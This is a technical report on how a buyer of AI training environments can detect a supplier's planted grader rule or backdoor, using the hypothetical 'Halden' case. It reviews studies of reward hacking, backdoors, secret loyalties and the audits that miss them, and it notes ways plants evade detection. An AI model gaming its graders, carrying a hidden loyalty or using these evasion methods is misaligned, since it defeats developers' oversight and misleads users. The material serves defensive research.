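An independent grader shares no code, data or author with the supplier's grader. A second grader that shares any of these may still catch ordinary mistakes, but it can repeat the planted fault the buyer is looking for.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared a flawed grader with a perfect second one. A model with 4 billion parameters had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. Each policy was a short list of rules over 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which facts mattered in each situation. The model was trained with the flawed grader, which gave full marks if the cited facts were enough to settle the decision, however many irrelevant ones the model added. The exact grader scored the same explanations alongside. By the end of training, the model had learned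 to cite nearly every fact. The flawed grader's average score on unseen policies was 0.940, while the exact score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested a grader that worked from a copy of the policy with one rule missing. It got 10.1% of all decisions wrong, and no audit could have detected this without the full policy. If a supplier leaves a requirement out of the specification and the buyer gives that same specification to a second grader, the two graders will agree on every answer the omission affects.

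Shared reference solutions cause the same problem. Suppose the supplier's reference solutions for the 200 Halden tasks all use Halden's library, and the library introduces a flaw into some of them. Hidden tests derived from those solutions would treat the flaw as correct behaviour. For tasks based on open-source projects, the buyer can instead use the developers' own fix from the project's public history. For tasks based on a private repository, the buyer may have to pay someone to solve a sample of them again.

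Shared models are harder to avoid, because different language models make many of the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this on 1,000 items. If *k* judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

independent judges. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51, even when their verdict was unanimous, and changing the model family, the style of the prompt or the training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

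A developer's own judge may also have picked up the preference for Halden's library, if the developer built it from a model that trained on last year's delivery from the same supplier. It would then approve the answers it was meant to flag. A model that never trained on the supplier's environments is safer, even if it is somewhat weaker.

Some of the same people may have worked on another supplier's grader, since freelance experts can work for several suppliers. All suppliers can also use the same open-source checking libraries. Even graders that share code can disagree, however. Gupta and Joshi cite two configurations of one maths library that disagreed on 49.9% of correct answers written in different but equivalent forms. Two graders can therefore disagree often about formatting and still share a planted flaw.

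### How often do honest graders reward wrong answers?

A buyer needs to know how many disagreements an honest grader produces before they can recognise a suspicious number. The best evidence comes from coding tasks, and all of it concerns accidental defects.

The November 2026 version of Rajan's audit began with 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real bug reports from Python projects. An attacking model saw the report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, and tried to write patches (code changes) that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan compared the text of each passing patch with the reference solution, then ran both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had chosen, and counted only patches that behaved differently from the reference.

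With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 11 of the 49 tasks (22.4%) accepted such a patch. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%. The tests were identical, so a defect rate means little unless the attacker is named. Some of these patches may be valid alternatives to the reference solution. The rates fall to 8.2% and 21.8% if we count only patches that behave differently from the reference on an input from the bug report.

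The comparison with the reference solution removed many false alarms. Three of the 14 tasks Sonnet 4 had passed would accept only the real fix. When Rajan hid the reference solution from Sonnet 5.5, 28 of its 91 passing patches were the real fix, even though the instructions asked for a fake one.

An attack shows what a grader would accept, but Rajan also looked at what graders had already rewarded. The data were recorded attempts from SWE-smith, a public collection whose makers kept attempts with patches that passed the tests and used them to train an open coding agent. Rajan ran 873 of these patches beside the reference solutions, leaving out patches with the same text. Of the 873, 60.7% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 19.4% did so on a case the bug report described. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the patches in the second group and judged 60 of them wrong, or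 6.9% of the 873. It called 91 harmless, for example because only the order of the output differed, and was unsure about 18.

A second model, which didn't see those verdicts, marked 56 of the same 60 patches wrong, along with another 32. The share of wrong patches is therefore 6.4% if both reviews have to agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled these cases, and the 12 code repositories weren't a random sample. One of the rewarded patches stopped a server that issues login tokens from requiring an encrypted connection. That would have looked like a serious attack if a supplier had planted it.

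Buyers who write hidden tests with a language model should expect most of them to be faulty. Of 105 model-written tests that ran properly in Rajan's repair experiment, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Typical causes were a wrong import or an assertion that demanded the opposite of the documented behaviour. Running every new test on the reference solution catches these faults, but it also makes the second grader depend on the supplier's solution, so it is worth having somebody read the failures instead of just discarding them. In one configuration, a model judge reported that the new tests had repaired 7 of 8 defective tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

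Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, report a larger audit of tasks that a model does by typing commands into a terminal. Three models that did not see the grader's code tried to get the reward without doing the task, and succeeded on 409 of 1,860 tasks (22%). A language model decided which of the successful attempts were cheating. The team checked the first 49 affected environments by hand and found no false positives.

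*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report, apparently describes the same audit, since it has the same 3,632 cheating attempts. It lists 323 exploitable tasks out of 1,968, or 16%. Both reports list 238 exploitable tasks from one source, SETA, but they differ on the Terminal-Bench family, where the earlier report lists 85 and the later one 171. Either share could be right, depending on how one counts overlapping tasks.

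| Material | What the figure counts | Rate | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Tasks that accept an attacker's patch | 22.4% or 57.8% of 49 | Rajan |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | Tasks that accept an attacker's patch | 23% of 100 | Rajan |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Tasks that accept an attacker's patch | 8.0% of 112 | Rajan |
| Five terminal benchmarks | Tasks that accept an attacker's shortcut | 22% of 1,860 | Zeng and colleagues |
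| SWE-smith | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 6.9% of 873 | Rajan |
| R2E-Gym | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 5.4% of 485 | Rajan |
| Open-SWE-Traces | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 2.3% of 384 | Rajan |
| DeepSWE 1.1 leaderboard | Rewarded patches judged wrong | 0.9% of 1,344 | Rajan |

The first four rows measure how many tasks can go wrong when a model tries to cheat, and the last four measure how many rewarded answers did go wrong. A buyer who compares two graders on ordinary rollouts needs the second kind of figure, but even that depends heavily on the method. Rajan notes that another team's tool, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE, though with different models, attempts and standards. The buyer should measure its own honest rate, with its own second grader, on tasks it has good reason to trust.

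Success rates are a poor substitute for independent grading as a way to find bad graders. Across 134 published sets of results, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same rated difficulty. Most of that gap reflected whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass a task at all, and Rajan found only modest evidence that weak tests had any further effect.

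A buyer can also repair a grader and compare the original with the repaired version. Zeng and colleagues first move the scoring into a separate sandbox that receives only the files the task asks for. One model then reads the grader's code and attacks it, and another patches each hole. They keep a patch only if it passes review, known good solutions still pass, and a fresh model can still solve the task honestly. On 102 terminal tasks, this cut Claude Opus 5's rate of successful cheating from 69.9% to 12.1% of attempts. When Opus 5 could read the grader, the rate fell only from 99.3% to 63.1%. The rate of honest success barely changed, from 93.1% to 91.2%, but it fell to 71.2% when the team left out the checks on patches.

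In the disguised Halden grader, this process would probably remove the exception for "unreliable vendors", and rescoring old rollouts with the repaired grader would show which rewards disappear. But the repaired grader isn't independent, because it still contains the supplier's tests, including any planted flaw that the attacking model missed.

### How an honest error rate hides a plant

Suppose the buyer uses a second grader to check 1,000 answers that the Halden supplier's grader has rewarded, each from a different task. The second grader normally disagrees with 7% of rewarded answers, close to Rajan's figure for SWE-smith. Twenty of the 1,000 answers come from tasks that name Halden, and 10 of those 20 are wrong but were rewarded because of the planted rule.

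| | Answers checked | Expected wrong, honest grader | Expected wrong, planted rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that name Halden | 20 | 1.4 | 10 |
| All other tasks | 980 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Total | 1,000 | 70 (7.0%) | 78.6 (7.9%) |

The total rises by less than one percentage point. With an honest rate of 7%, the number of wrong answers in a sample of 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 8, so 79 would not stand out. To have an 80% chance of noticing the higher total, the buyer would have to check about 7,100 answers and know the honest rate exactly, which nobody does, given how much the published rates vary.

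The picture changes if the buyer looks at the Halden tasks separately. With an honest error rate of 7%, the chance of at least 10 wrong answers among 20 is

$$\sum_{k=10}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.07^k\, 0.93^{20-k} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about 3 in 10 million. The same 1,000 answers that revealed nothing in total are overwhelming evidence once the buyer divides them by the right feature. A group of answers that share a feature, such as a company name or an imported package, is called a slice.

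The calculation treats the 20 answers as independent, so each comes from a different task. Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53 across eight answers to the same problem. With that correlation, 20 answers made up of four rollouts on each of five tasks would provide less information than eight independent answers. A single task with a poorly written test could then produce four wrong answers and make a slice with no planted reward look suspicious.

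The second grader's accuracy also matters. If a lenient judge accepts a third of the wrong Halden answers, the buyer sees about 7 disagreements out of 20 instead of 10. With the same 7% background, the chance of seeing that many by accident is about 3 in 10,000. That is unlikely for any one slice, but a buyer who examines a thousand slices should expect some unlikely results by chance.

### Searching many slices

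A buyer who doesn't already suspect Halden has to check every company, package, repository and author. Suppose there are 1,000 slices of 20 answers each and no planted reward. Each slice has about a 1.1% chance of containing 5 or more wrong answers, so about 11 slices will reach that number by luck.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of slices. For 1,000 slices, the threshold becomes 0.00005. The Halden slice with 10 wrong answers would meet the corrected threshold even with 180,000 slices. With 7 wrong answers, it would miss the threshold at 1,000 slices, but the buyer can check 20 fresh answers from the same tasks. Because the buyer chose the slice using the first batch, it can judge the second batch without correcting for the slices it discarded.

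Slices also differ for innocent reasons. Hard tasks may have more accepted errors than easy ones, so the fair comparison for Halden tasks is with other tasks of similar difficulty, not with the overall 7%. The second grader may also be wrong. If the buyer's machine lacks Halden's library, the second grader will fail every correct answer that uses it, and the slice will look exactly like one with a planted reward. Someone has to read a few of the answers before accusing the supplier.

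### When nobody looks at the right feature

If the buyer divides the 1,000 answers only by repository, they can miss the plant again. With 40 repositories and the Halden tasks spread evenly among them, each repository has 25 answers and an average of 1.97 wrong ones instead of 1.75. Dividing by difficulty might help a little. If all 20 Halden answers were among the 250 hardest, about 26 of those 250 would be wrong instead of 17.5. Chance alone would produce a count that high about 3% of the time, and most people would conclude that hard tasks have worse tests.

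Arunkumar and colleagues saw something similar when they tested their trained model on 14 real security policies. The model still padded its explanations with irrelevant facts, but averaging two aspects of quality into one score hid the padding. An evaluator who thought to count the cited facts would have detected it.

A trigger that depends on the task must be visible to the model, so it must appear in the task text, the files or the simulated software's responses. A script can create a slice for each word, file name and imported package found there, so no one has to guess in advance which will matter.

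A rule is harder to detect if it depends on a combination of features, such as a task that names Halden and also involves a database. With 600 features there are 179,700 pairs, and the result of 10 wrong answers out of 20 would barely remain significant after correcting for that many slices. Each pair also covers fewer answers than either feature alone. If the trigger occurs in one task in a thousand, a random sample of 1,000 answers will contain about one case, and no way of dividing the sample will reveal the rule.

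The disagreements are therefore worth reading as well as counting. The example has only about 79, few enough for one person to read, and in 10 of them the answer imports the same little-known library. A reader might notice this even if no one had made a slice for that library. Grouping the disagreements by what the answers do, instead of by the wording of the tasks, also works when the trigger is a complicated combination, because the planted rule has to reward some recognisable behaviour.

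A buyer can test its whole procedure by planting a rule itself. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) uses a related idea to measure cheating. It builds known flaws into the environments so that a program can flag every use of them without human or model judges. For a purchased grader, one employee could make a private copy, add a rule that favours an invented firm, Norvik, rescore old rollouts and give the results to the team that runs the second grader. If the team doesn't find Norvik, it would probably have missed Halden too.

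## Can training with and without one supplier's environments reveal an implant?

A planted rule that passes every check on the grader must still change the model's behaviour to achieve anything. A developer can look for that change by training one model with a supplier's environments and one without, then comparing how they behave. This leave-one-supplier-out comparison doesn't depend on where the supplier hid the rule, so it covers the task texts and simulated software as well as the grader. But it takes extra training runs, and the developer has to measure the behaviour that the rule changes.

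### Two runs that differ in one supplier

Both runs should start from the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's parameters) and use the same settings and amount of computing. Settings can change how well an implant works. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in agents that had already learned to control simulated robots. The attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with ordinary training and 32.6% of the time with SAM, a training method that favours parameter values where small changes do little harm. A developer who changed methods between the two runs could wrongly blame the supplier for a difference caused by the change.

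The developer must also decide what the second model trains on in place of the supplier's environments. Suppose the Halden supplier provides most of the developer's database tasks. If the developer deletes them without replacing them, the second model will be worse at databases and will write less database code of every kind, including code that uses Halden's library. The developer would see use of the library drop but couldn't tell whether this came from removing an implant or a skill.

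| What the second model trains on | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| The other suppliers' tasks, in a shorter run | An implant, lost skill or less training |
| More tasks from the other suppliers | An implant or lost skill |
| Tasks of the same kind and difficulty from elsewhere | An implant, or whatever differences remain between the tasks |
| The same tasks, scored by an independent grader | A planted rule or an accidental bug in the supplier's grader |

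Rescoring the same tasks gives the clearest result about the grader. It can't reveal poisoned tasks or a manipulated simulator, because both models train on them. A developer who is worried about either needs replacement tasks.

Even training on a package with no implant would teach a model that Halden's library exists and is sometimes useful. So the developer should count how often each model uses the library, and how often it does so when the library doesn't solve the problem.

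The developer needs several training runs with the supplier's environments and several without, using different random seeds. Even two runs on identical tasks end in somewhat different models, because the model samples its attempts at random and an early lucky success changes what it tries later. Repeating the runs shows how large these differences are.

The buyer should also write down what it will measure before looking at the results, because comparing many behaviours will turn up some differences by chance, as comparing many slices does.

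Guo and colleagues trained the same models with and without 200 poisoned tasks, which is close to this comparison, but they had written those tasks and knew the trigger. Mercor's figures for its 1,928 coding tasks cover one supplier's product, but they give only a model's success rate before and after training. In neither case did a developer compare its own suppliers.

### How many prompts and runs does it take?

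The numbers depend heavily on whether the developer knows the trigger. In the maths experiment by Guo and colleagues, requests with the trigger drew harmful answers from the clean Qwen2.5-7B 15.6% of the time and from the poisoned one 67.1%. Suppose the developer doesn't know the trigger, which happens to occur in 2% of its test prompts, and that both models have a rate of 15.6% on all the others. The poisoned model's average is then 0.98 × 15.6 + 0.02 × 67.1 = 16.6%, about one percentage point above the clean model's. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the 5% level, each model must answer about

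$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

prompts.

| Share of test prompts with the trigger | Clean model | Model with the implant | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, because the developer knows it | 15.6% | 67.1% | About a dozen |
| 10% | 15.6% | 20.8% | 880 |
| 2% | 15.6% | 16.6% | 20,000 |
| 0.1% | 15.6% | 15.65% | 7.8 million |

If the trigger is 20 times rarer, the developer needs about 400 times as many prompts. Guo's rates are based on eight attempts per prompt, so 20,000 prompts would require 160,000 answers from each model.

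Giving both models the same prompts can help. If they disagree on only 10% of them, the 20,000 falls to about 7,400.

More prompts don't reduce the variation between seeds. If the average rate varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one percentage point, as large as the effect itself, the developer would need about 15 runs of each kind, even with unlimited prompts. With a standard deviation of half a point, it would need four or five. If the developer knew the trigger, the effect would be 51.5 points, and three runs of each kind would be plenty.

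A developer should therefore not rely on the overall average. It can instead group the test prompts by the names and packages they mention, as with grader disagreements. With 1,000 such groups and a correction for testing them all, it needs about 32 prompts that contain the trigger. If 2% of prompts contain it, that means about 1,600 prompts per model instead of 20,000.

The choice of prompts matters even more. Few ordinary users will mention Halden, so the trigger could easily appear in fewer than one in a thousand prompts in a general test set. The best source of prompts is the supplier's own tasks with the details changed, as it is when testing the grader.

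### Smaller models and shorter runs

Repeating a frontier training run 15 times to check one supplier would be too expensive. A small stand-in model costs far less to train, and there is some evidence that an implant's effect doesn't depend much on model size. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician under a narrow condition. The behaviour appeared in 70.0%, 69.5% and 70.0%, respectively, of the conversations meant to produce it.

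That training used example conversations to show the models what to do, whereas a planted rule can reward only what a model already tries. If a large model uses Halden's library in 5% of its attempts, about 67 of the 200 Halden tasks will have at least one such attempt in a group of eight. If a small model uses it in 0.1% of its attempts, fewer than two will, and the small model may never acquire the implant.

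The stand-in's skill also affects what it learns. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so a rule that rewards failed answers will affect it more than it would a strong one. But a rule that slightly increases the reward for correct answers using Halden's library will have no effect on a model that never answers correctly. The developer should pick a stand-in that solves some of the tasks and sometimes uses the libraries and tools the tasks involve.

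The buyer can also train the stand-in model on only part of the delivery. When Guo and colleagues trained the 7B model on the 200 poisoned maths tasks alone, its rate of harmful answers with the trigger rose to 66.5%, almost the same as when those tasks were mixed into 8,000 clean ones. Training on the 200 tasks alone took 8,000 attempts instead of about 328,000.

This suggests a test for a purchased package. The developer could sort the 10,000 tasks by company, package or topic, split them into 50 batches of 200, and train a fresh copy of the stand-in on each batch. The 50 runs would take as many attempts in total as one run on the whole package. If the Halden tasks ended up in the same batch, every prompt from that batch would contain the trigger, and about a dozen test prompts could reveal the implant. If the sorting scattered them evenly, each batch would contain four, which is probably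 too few to teach the model anything. No one seems to have published a trial of this.

A developer can also save money by branching two runs from one checkpoint and stopping both early, but how early depends on the implant. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor, in which a fixed sentence makes the model declare its love for the politician, and it worked every time after 896 training examples. The conditional loyalty required the full set of about 60,000. A developer who stopped after 2,000 examples would have found the simple backdoor and probably missed the loyalty.

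One advantage of short runs is that they can expose a backdoor before the model learns to limit it to the trigger. After about 1,000 examples, the model with the simple backdoor produced the planted sentence in 21% of cases where the trigger was absent. By 16,000 examples, this had fallen to 1%. A few dozen prompts would have been enough to notice the 21% rate, even for someone who didn't know the trigger. Saving checkpoints throughout training and testing the early ones too is therefore worthwhile, although nobody has shown that implants learned from rewards are also imprecise at first.

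### Halving the pool of suppliers

A developer with 16 suppliers might notice a suspicious behaviour without knowing which supplier caused it. Leaving out each supplier in turn tak 16 extra runs for each seed. The developer could instead train on the environments of eight suppliers, check for the behaviour, and repeat the test on whichever half must contain the source. Each round halves the number of suspects, so four rounds leave one supplier.

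The developer can also do the four runs at the same time. Each of the 16 suppliers gets a four-digit binary number, from 0000 to 1111. The first run includes every supplier with a 1 in the first position, the second run every supplier with a 1 in the second position, and so on. If the behaviour appears only in the first and third runs, the source is supplier 1010. Supplier 0000 is in none of the runs, so four negative results point to it, provided the behaviour came from one of the 16.

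The method assumes that only one supplier is responsible. If suppliers 0011 and 0101 both planted the same behaviour, it would appear in the last three runs, and the developer would wrongly blame supplier 0111. Two suppliers could easily plant the same behaviour, because they may share contractors or resell the same tasks. A confirming run without the accused supplier would expose the mistake, because the behaviour would still appear.

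Errors also accumulate across the four runs. If each run is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time. Removing eight suppliers at once reduces the model's skill far more than removing one, so good replacement tasks are harder to find. And the developer can only use halving to trace a behaviour it already knows how to measure.

### Can attribution replace retraining?

Data attribution tries to estimate what removing some training data would have done without training again. The best-known tools for this are influence functions, which use gradients, the directions in which each piece of data pushed the model's parameters. In its simplest form, the score of a training attempt *z* is

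$$I(z) = -\eta\,\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta, z),\ \nabla_\theta f(\theta)\rangle$$

Here ℓ is the training loss on the attempt, η is the step size, and *f* measures the behaviour in question, such as the log-probability that the model imports Halden's library on a set of test prompts. The score is positive if learning from the attempt made the behaviour more likely. A developer could add up the scores for each supplier, or check whether the highest-scoring attempts come from the same 200 tasks.

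Attribution requires someone to choose *f*, so it doesn't help with a behaviour that nobody suspects. If *f* is the reward, attempts that earned planted rewards will look useful.

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty, which *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) analyses. The model produces its own training data, so removing one attempt changes what it tries next. Suppose an investigator deletes the first rewarded use of Halden's library from the training log and replays the rest. The later attempts in the log still use the library often, because the original model wrote them after learning to use it. If the training were actually run again without that first reward, the model might use the library less, leaving fewer such attempts to reward. Replay would then understate the first reward's effect.

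Rege gives an example in which replay and a genuine rerun show effects with opposite signs, so data that seems to encourage a behaviour discourages it. He also proves that a more complete set of replays doesn't solve this problem in general. It can be solved when the model affects future data only through its choice of action, the probabilities of those actions are known, and the logged data include everything the altered model might do. Single-answer coding tasks from a fixed list come close to meeting these conditions, but tasks where a model works with simulated software over many steps are further from them.

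Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, tested such estimates on two simulated robot tasks. Their method traces the effect of removing an attempt through later updates and through the new attempts that the changed model would make. They removed sets of training data, retrained, and compared the results with the predictions. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the simpler gradient score. Accounting for the new attempts made almost no difference, but these experiments covered only two rounds of training, while a language model may go through thousands.

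They also found that some attempts at landing a simulated spacecraft looked harmful over a short period but helped over a longer one. Short runs can mislead a developer in the same way.

The scores can still help improve training. Liu and colleagues used them to filter data while training GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, to be less toxic. The model reached its targets more than three times as fast on average as with ordinary training. But scores that improve a training set on average can still be far too noisy to justify accusing a supplier. They suit cases where the behaviour is already known, and can suggest which tasks to read first. Their use on language models with automatic graders is also recent, and *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) treats it as an open question for selecting training data.

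### What to measure when nobody knows the trigger

Asking a model directly is a poor way to find a hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger summarise a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues. Some teams trained models with hidden objectives, and other teams, with different amounts of access, tried to find them. Methods that examined the models' internals could recover the objectives, but asking the models directly never worked at realistic levels of access.

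Lamerton and Roger's own experiment is closer to a secret loyalty. They trained their models on 60,237 invented conversations. In some, the user held extreme views that would benefit the chosen politician if acted on, and the model encouraged the user to go ahead. In others, the views weren't extreme or would benefit a different politician, and the model refused. The trained models encouraged the user in at most 2.5% of conversations where they were trained to refuse, and in at most 1% of those about another politician.

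The auditors could only talk to the models. They tried five techniques, such as asking direct questions or writing the start of an answer for the model to complete. They collected 30 answers from each model with each technique.

| What the auditor knows | Detection rate with the five techniques |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
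| The politician's name, but not the condition | 0% to 17%, depending on model and technique |

In the Halden case, the second row would apply to an auditor who knew only that some company might benefit. If the auditor tested every plausible company by name, the fourth row would apply to each test, and most attempts failed even under those conditions.

The ordinary training examples helped to hide the loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger trained a 7B model without the refusals, it also encouraged users in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, which would have made the loyalty easier to detect. Someone planting a reward rule doesn't need to add examples to get this effect. The 9,800 ordinary tasks in the Halden package give no extra reward for using the library, so training on them teaches the model to limit the habit to tasks that name Halden.

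Comparison with a clean model can show whether a suspicious behaviour was present before training, which better questions to the trained model can't. An automated auditor given full details of a planted loyalty to a politician got loyal behaviour from the trained 1.5B model in 40% of 20 conversations. But the original 1.5B model, which had no planted loyalty, produced loyal-looking answers in 70%. Someone who audited only the trained model could have mistaken ordinary bad behaviour for an implant. Swapping the politician's name gave a clearer result on the 7B model, with detection rates of 18% for the correct politician and 4% to 8% for four others.

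The developer can also use a clean model to search for differences without choosing a behaviour first. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, it computes

$$D(x, y) = \log \pi_{\text{with}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{without}}(y \mid x)$$

where the two probabilities come from the models trained with and without the supplier. It then sorts the answers by *D* and reads the ones at the top. If the chance of importing Halden's library on some prompt is 60% in one model and 5% in the other, that choice alone adds about 2.5 to *D*. The developer reads these probabilities directly from the models, so it doesn't have to estimate them from thousands of answers. A handful of prompts that mention Halden might be enough, though harmless differences in skill will also be near the top of the list.

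Amplifying the difference between the two models can make rare behaviour easier to see. The developer multiplies the difference between the scores they give each possible next word, then adds the result to the first model's scores. If a word has a 2% chance in the first model and 1% in the second, adding five times the difference raises it to about 41%. The prompt still has to contain the trigger or something close to it.

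This comparison assumes that the model trained without the supplier's environments doesn't have the implant. If the starting checkpoint had already trained on last year's delivery from the same supplier, or another supplier resells the same tasks, both models may have the implant and the difference between them will be small.

### Searching for the trigger

Trigger searches began with simpler systems. PolicyCleanse, a 2022 method for agents that compete in simulated games, trained an opponent to look for movements that made the suspect agent's rewards collapse. A model with the Halden implant may not lose any reward, and language has far more possible triggers than those games do.

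Newer methods look for traces of the training data. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

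This may work less well for a planted reward. A model that learns from example texts can memorise them. But GRPO raises the probability of the model's answers, not of the task text, so the model is less likely to memorise the word "Halden" in the tasks.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method for finding backdoor triggers from a model's parameters, without running the model. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models (the larger has a few hundred million parameters). An attacker who knew the method could defeat it completely by leaving some layers out of the training and filling them with noise. A supplier of environments can't do that, because the developer runs the training. The method might therefore be harder to evade with a planted rule than with a tampered model from the internet, if it works at all on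 large models trained by reinforcement learning.

Unlike most people who search for triggers, the developer has the supplier's tasks. It could collect, say, 5,000 names and packages from them, put each into a dozen standard prompts, and compare the two models' answers. That takes 60,000 prompts per model. About 250 harmless names would show a difference by chance, and retesting them with 28 fresh prompts each would take another 7,000. This works no matter how rarely users mention Halden. It doesn't work for triggers that combine two names, because 5,000 names make about 12.5 million pairs, which is too many to test.

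### Comparing the models' internals

A model computes large sets of numbers, called activations, from a prompt and uses them to produce the next word. Two models can give the same answer with different activations, so comparing their activations may reveal an implant that their answers don't.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals. They averaged the difference in activations over the first few words of random web texts, translated that average into related words, and added it back into the model to see how its writing changed. An AI agent given these results identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models, using at most five test prompts. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, using up to 50 prompts.

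But these models had trained on one narrow subject. When the team mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents could no longer reliably identify the purpose. The Halden tasks make up only 2% of one supplier's package, so an average over random text would probably not reveal them.

Crosscoders, a more elaborate tool, learn a common list of features for two models and show which features only one of them uses. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) argues that the standard versions aren't sensitive enough to small changes between closely related models, such as those in a leave-one-supplier-out comparison. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents the approach as a first step that needs checking by other methods.

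Comparing activations prompt by prompt seems more promising. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to match the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Because those prompts don't contain the trigger, the public model learns the suspect's normal activity without its hidden behaviour. The prompts where the two models still differ most are the ones to investigate.

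The team tested eight backdoored models, and prompts with the trigger stood out in all of them, by between 7 and 205 standard deviations on one measure. The lowest score came from a backdoor that required two conditions at once. Related prompts often stood out too. For example, one model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user was obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored six standard deviations above normal, although they didn't set off the behaviour. A developer could therefore find the right subject area without guessing the trigger.

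Another test used a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning. The group of prompts about automated grading criteria ranked first out of 518. But nearly all of that model's training concerned grading, so the result may reflect the training's subject more than the cheating.

The model trained without the supplier's environments would be a natural starting point for a developer using this method, since it is closely related to the suspect model and never saw the supplier's tasks. The models tested all had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, however, and meaningless triggers have no related prompts that could reveal them. An invented name like Halden may fall between meaningful and meaningless triggers, because the model can connect it with data formats and software libraries. Haselhorst and colleagues also warn that comparing a model before and after training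 can't establish whether anyone planted a behaviour deliberately.

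## How can a planted rule be told from an honest mistake?

Comparing models can trace a habit to one supplier, and reading the grader's code can find the branch that taught it, but neither method shows why the branch is there. The buyer removes an unexplained branch either way, but the follow-up work depends on the reason. If it was a mistake, the supplier repairs the grader and the buyer rescores the affected tasks. But if someone planted it, the buyer has to assume that person may have planted others and hidden them better. The buyer must then recheck every package from the same supplier, every model trained on those packages, and any later model trained on those models' output.

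The size of that job depends on who planted the rule. If it was one employee, the buyer can start with the code that employee touched. If it was an intruder, everything the supplier has shipped since the break-in is suspect, and if it was the supplier itself, everything it has ever delivered is suspect.

Intent can also change how the authorities classify an incident. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced AI. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, a "control incident" requires a significant action that nobody instructed, and the agencies treat the actions of an intentionally backdoored model as instructed. Suppose a model with the Halden habit installs Halden's library on a system its operator had put off limits. That could be a control incident if the habit came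 from a bug, but probably not if someone planted it.

### Signs of intent and their innocent explanations

| Sign | In the Halden grader | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The reward depends on something irrelevant to the task | A vendor's name decides whether a failed answer earns 1 | Someone patched one troublesome case and made the condition too broad |
| An identifiable party gains | More code uses Halden's library | Any exception that names a product helps somebody |
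| Unrelated tasks contain the same rule | 200 tasks share the exception | An engineer copied a template |
| The code obscures what it does | The name is in a settings file, and a comment blames outages | Names belong in settings files, and comments go out of date |
| The rule arrived after the buyer accepted the package | A later version adds the vendor list | Suppliers fix bugs after delivery |

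None of these signs proves anything alone, but the buyer can check most of the innocent explanations. If the exception was for outages, there should be a record of an outage, and other vendors with unreliable servers should be on the list too. If a late change fixed a bug, there should be a bug report, and the release notes should mention the fix.

Honest mistakes should favour different companies, so it helps to look at several errors together. Suppose the buyer finds eight errors in tasks where four vendors compete. If the errors arose independently and each was equally likely to favour any of the four, the chance that all eight favour Halden is (1/4)⁸, about 1 in 65,000. But if an engineer made one mistake and pasted it into eight files, the chance is 1 in 4. The buyer therefore needs to know whether the errors have a common origin. Three differently written rules that all help Halden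 are much harder to explain by copying than 200 identical ones.

Clear, readable code doesn't clear the author either, because a careful one can make a plant look like an ordinary slip.

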